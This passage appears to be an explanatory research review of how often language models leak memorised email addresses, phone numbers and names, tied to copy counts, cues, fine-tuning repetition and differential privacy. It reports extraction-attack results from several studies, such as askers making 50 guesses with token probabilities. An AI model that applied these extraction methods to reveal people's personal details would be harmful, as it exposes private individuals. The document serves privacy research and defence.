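| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 | 0.3% | 64 of 4,323 | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 | 0.7% | 245 of 8,238 | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 | 2.5% | 264 of 4,146 | 6.4% |
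| 50 or more (phones 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 | 26.9% | 375 of 1,425 | 26.3% |

The models were about 160 times as likely to reveal an address with at least 50 copies as one with a single copy. For phone numbers, the ratio between the top and bottom rows was about 19. Both ratios are uncertain because they depend on only 3 addresses and 8 phone numbers with one copy.

### A rule based on the number of copies

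Suppose a developer had used these counts to protect people, by removing every value with 14 or more copies before training. The rule would have covered about a fifth of the addresses and a fifth of the phone numbers. If removing them had not changed how the models handled the rest, the rule would have missed:

- 3 + 76 + 49 + 189 = 317 of the 1,843 recovered addresses, or 17%;
- 8 + 135 + 64 + 245 = 452 of the 1,091 recovered phone numbers, or 41%.

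That is a good return for the addresses and a poor one for the phone numbers.

The rule might miss a larger share if people sent more queries. Ten times as many outputs would make a value that seldom appears about ten times as likely to turn up, but would increase the chance by a smaller factor for a value that already appears often. If all the addresses in one row of the table were equally easy to produce, the formula for repeated tries given earlier implies that ten times as many outputs would recover about 10,300 addresses, and the rule would miss 30% of them. The true figure could be quite different, because addresses with the same count differ a good deal in how easy they are to produce.

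A high count does not mean that a value will leak, either. Of the 4,422 addresses with at least 50 copies, 3,231 (73%) did not appear in any of the 315,000 outputs. The share for the most repeated phone numbers was 74%.

### Details that a model can guess

A model can produce a real email address without having memorised it. Makhlouf and colleagues note that many company addresses consist of a first name, a dot and a last name, so a model that has learned an employee's name can construct the address. Phone numbers can also be partly guessable, because numbers at one company often share their first six digits, which leaves 10,000 possible endings. If the company used 2,000 of them, a random ending would match a number in use one time in five.

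Guessing may explain why the number of copies matters so little in the upper rows of the table. Kandpal and colleagues found that long strings with 10 copies in the training data appeared in model output about 1,000 times as often as strings with one. In the Enron data, going from one copy to between 6 and 13 raises recovery only fourfold for addresses and twofold for phone numbers. Lucky guesses would shrink these increases because they don't depend on the number of copies. But all seven models were trained on the Enron emails, so none can serve as a comparison to show how many values guessing alone would recover.

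Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tried to separate guessing from memory. They tested three models on contact details in 32 languages from the models' training data. For each detail, they measured how much of it the asker had already supplied:

cue = length of the longest stretch shared by the query and the detail / length of the detail

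An asker who supplies the name "Jane Smith" has supplied nearly all of an address that begins "janesmith", apart from the domain.

The largest model (13 billion weights) reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers when given the 100 tokens before each one. The average cue was 0.90 for the addresses it reproduced and 0.50 for the others. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. The cue for reproduced phone numbers was often high because the preceding text contained a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues kept only the cases with a cue below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero. The models could also complete some addresses that were not in their training data if the cue was strong enough.

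*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) found a much higher rate in the Pythia models. It used a sample of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numerical addresses of devices on a network) from the Pile, all confirmed by hand to be genuine. Pythia 6.9B reproduced 13.6% of these exactly when given up to 80 of the preceding tokens. The rate was about 20% for email addresses, 14% for IP addresses and 4% for phone numbers (6 of 142).

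Subramani and colleagues did not control for cues. An email address often resembles a nearby name, so cues could account for some of the difference between email addresses and phone numbers. The two studies also used different models and corpora. Neither reports recovery by number of copies, so repetition could also explain part of the gap between them.

Luo and colleagues conclude that cues explain reported leaks of personal details better than memorisation does. That is a fair conclusion about their three models, but their method cannot rule out memorisation when cues are strong, because a model may have memorised an address that it could also have guessed. To find out whether the number of copies matters when cues stay the same, researchers have to control that number themselves.

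### Controlled repetition in fine-tuning

Noor and colleagues did this in the fine-tuning experiment described earlier. The table shows the share of the inserted email addresses and phone numbers that each model revealed after ordinary training.

| Copies | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 46.9% | 16.4% | 0% | 0% |
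| 10 | 88.1% | 64.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.7% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

Each row contains different values, so differences in their difficulty could have affected the results. Noor and colleagues then tested Gemma 2 2B with the same 50 values at every copy count. The model reproduced none of them at one copy, 36% at 5, 90% at 10 and 98% at 50. The cues were also the same each time, so repetition must have caused the increase.

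The results also show that a copy count is a poor guide to risk unless the model is known. At 10 copies, two models revealed more than half of the values, while Gemma 3 1B and VaultGemma 1B revealed almost none. Gemma 3 1B revealed more than half only at 50 copies, and VaultGemma 1B never reached half.

Training settings made as much difference as the choice of model. In separate runs, Noor and colleagues used the settings that gave each model the best results on its ordinary tasks. With 10 copies, Gemma 3 1B then revealed 94% of the values, compared with 1.1% in the table, and VaultGemma revealed 96%. With a single copy, Gemma 3 1B revealed about 30%, though this figure varied widely between runs.

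The thresholds in the table also understate how many times each value appeared in training. Training made three passes over the data, so 10 copies meant 30 presentations and 50 copies meant 150. The fine-tuning data had only about 83,000 examples, so 10 copies is a far higher relative frequency than most private details would have in a large corpus. The training examples also prompted for the missing value in the same way as the test, which probably made recovery easier. The experiment is good evidence that repetition raises the risk, but developers can't use it to set a safe number of copies.

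### Counting values and counting passages

Makhlouf and colleagues counted how often a value occurs, while most of the studies described earlier counted how often a passage occurs. The two counts can differ greatly. A manager's phone number may occur once in each of 50 different messages. Each message then has a duplicate count of one, and a program that searches for long repeated passages may find none. Another phone number may occur 50 times because a colleague forwarded a single message 49 times, in which case the whole message has 50 copies. The Enron table puts both phone numbers in the same row because each occurs 50 times.

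An experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that it matters whether repeated text is reworded or copied exactly. They trained versions of their Hubble models on biographies of made-up people, reworded each time they appeared. When the biographies were repeated many times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on reworded versions was better than the one trained on exact copies at supplying a detail when given only the person's name.

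Shilov and colleagues found that a paraphrase adds much less to verbatim reproduction than an exact copy does. A model that reads the same fact in many wordings apparently learns the fact better, but each wording worse, than one that reads exact copies. A phone number that appears in 50 different messages could therefore be easier to extract using the person's name than one that appears in 50 copies of the same message, even though a count of repeated passages would miss the first number.

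Counting values is also a problem because different people can share the same value. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. Patients' names appeared in the input text but not in the output the models were trained to produce. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the number of times a name occurred in the records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it.

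Szep and colleagues call frequency a poor predictor of memorisation and suggest that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more. For instance, names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made its weight updates about ten times larger.

This is weaker evidence against an effect of copies than it seems. An R² of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, which is moderate. The test also supplied the first letter of the name and accepted any name from the records, whoever it belonged to. By that measure, the model produced 9,638 names before it was trained on the records and 11,754 afterwards, so most of the names could have come from what it had already learned about which names are common. A surname may also occur often in hospital records because many patients have it, in which case its count is closer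 to a word frequency than to the number of copies of anyone's record.

### What the asker already knows

The risk from a given number of copies can depend heavily on what the asker already knows. The Hubble biographies listed details such as nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address and occupation. When the asker knew most of a person's details, the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus supplied the missing one with almost 100% accuracy at 16 copies. Some of these tests only required the model to choose among candidates, which is easier than producing the answer. Accuracy was much lower when the asker knew only the name.

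Results for occupations, email addresses and identification codes also differed from those for other types of detail, so a model may have memorised one fact from a biography and not another, even though both had the same number of copies.

Even the direction of the question can matter. Wei and colleagues also inserted chat logs in which users revealed facts about themselves. Given a username, the models did little better than chance (10%) at choosing the right description of the user from ten. Given the description, they chose the right username at best 34% of the time, for chats with 64 copies.

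Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, varied how much the asker knew, using data with little repetition. They took medical questions from an online forum, added invented personal details, and turned them into conversations between a patient and a chatbot. The average person appeared in fewer than three conversations. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on these conversations, and an asker who could see the model's token probabilities made 50 guesses for each detail. The table shows how often the 50 guesses included the right answer, for the original model and the fine-tuned one.

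| Detail | Asker knows the rest of the record: original | Fine-tuned | Asker knows only the name: original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 8.0% | 22.6% | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Email address | 9.0% | 20.8% | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Date of birth | 0% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2% |

The original model had never seen these people, so its correct answers were guesses. Subtracting those guesses leaves a gain of about 15 percentage points for the city when the asker knew the rest of the record, and about 5 points when the asker knew only the name. For email addresses, the gains were about 12 and 8 points, respectively. Dates of birth remained almost impossible to recover.

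A few occurrences can therefore be enough for some leakage in fine-tuning, at least when the asker gets 50 guesses. These figures also measure something more specific than the Enron figures. Furukawa and Oprea counted a success only if the model gave the named person's own detail, while Makhlouf and colleagues counted any listed address or number. Thousands of people live in a given city, so how often its name occurs in the data doesn't indicate whether a model will connect it with one of them.

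### Differential privacy

Developers can also limit what a model learns from each example, without counting copies. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the result of training depends very little on any single example. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of training data that differ in one example, and let *S* be any set of possible results. A training method *M* is differentially private, with parameters *ε* and *δ*, if for all such *D*, *D*′ and *S*

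*P*(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × *P*(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + *δ*

Smaller values of *ε* and *δ* mean stronger protection. The usual method combines gradient clipping with random noise in every update.

Noor and colleagues used *ε* = 5 and *δ* = 0.00001. Suppose a model that has never seen a certain phone number has a one in ten million chance of giving it in a particular answer. Since *e*^5 is about 148, training on one example that contains the number can raise that chance to at most 148 in ten million plus *δ*, or about 1 in 40,000.

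Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. If *k* examples contain the number, the multiplier grows from *e*^*ε* to *e*^(*kε*). With 50 copies and *ε* = 5, it is *e*^250, a 109-digit number, which is too large for the bound to rule anything out. To protect a repeated value, a developer would have to apply the guarantee to everything that concerns one person, or remove most of the copies first.

In practice, the noise protected repeated values far better than the guarantee requires. Noor and colleagues made 9,600 attempts to recover values, including some with 50 copies, from models they had fine-tuned with differential privacy, and none succeeded. Sampling ten answers for each value also recovered nothing. Clipping without noise was much less reliable. In Llama 3.2 1B, it cut recovery at 10 copies from 64% to 2%, but the model still revealed every value with 50 copies. Gemma 3 1B revealed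 more of the values with 50 copies with clipping than without it.

The protection reduced the models' accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Llama 3.2 1B fell from 79% to 47%, Gemma 2 2B from 87% to 74%, and VaultGemma from 54% to 32%, which is about chance with three possible answers.

VaultGemma's developers used differential privacy in pretraining, but that guarantee doesn't cover text added later. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model revealed almost half of the new values with 50 copies. The training settings may explain better than privacy why it needed more copies to start revealing values in the main experiment, since under the other settings it revealed nearly all the values with 10 copies.

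Szep and colleagues report more mixed results for differential privacy. When they supplied the first letter, their 1-billion-parameter model reproduced an average of 46 of the correct names after ordinary fine-tuning and 27 after private fine-tuning. They stress that some leakage remained, but the model had reproduced 25 before it saw any of the records, so most of the 27 may have been guesses, which no training method can prevent.

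### Probability and harm

A count can at best help to estimate how likely a model is to reveal something. To decide what to protect first, a developer also needs to know how much harm would follow:

expected harm = probability of disclosure × harm if it happens

In the Enron data, an address with at least 50 copies was about 160 times as likely to appear as one with a single copy. Their expected harm is therefore equal if disclosing the rarer address would do 160 times as much damage. For phone numbers, the equivalent ratio is about 19. Harms could plausibly differ by that much. A model does little harm by repeating an office number found at the bottom of every email, but someone hiding from a violent former partner could be killed if it repeated a number they had given to one friend.

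Copy counts may be highest for the least sensitive values, because people repeat the contact details they want others to have and mention a diagnosis or a password as rarely as they can. If so, a developer who protects only the most repeated values would be protecting the least sensitive ones.

The harm also depends on what appears with the value. A phone number without a name is of little use to a stranger, but the same number next to a name and an illness is far more serious. Someone who could not check the 1,632 addresses in the example above could not pick out the 27 real ones. Even part of a value can be harmful. Subramani and colleagues found that Pythia models gave the correct area code about five times as often as the complete phone number, and an area code can show roughly where someone lives.

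One way to protect secrets that occur only once is to find personal details by type and mask them all, however often they appear. Furukawa and Oprea tested a widely used program that does this. It found email addresses fairly well but missed nearly half of the place names, and it sometimes mistook quantities of medicine for dates of birth. Masking also made the models less useful. When a medical task legitimately required personal details, such as correcting a patient's letter to a doctor, the model trained on masked data gave a response without leftover masks only 64% of the time.
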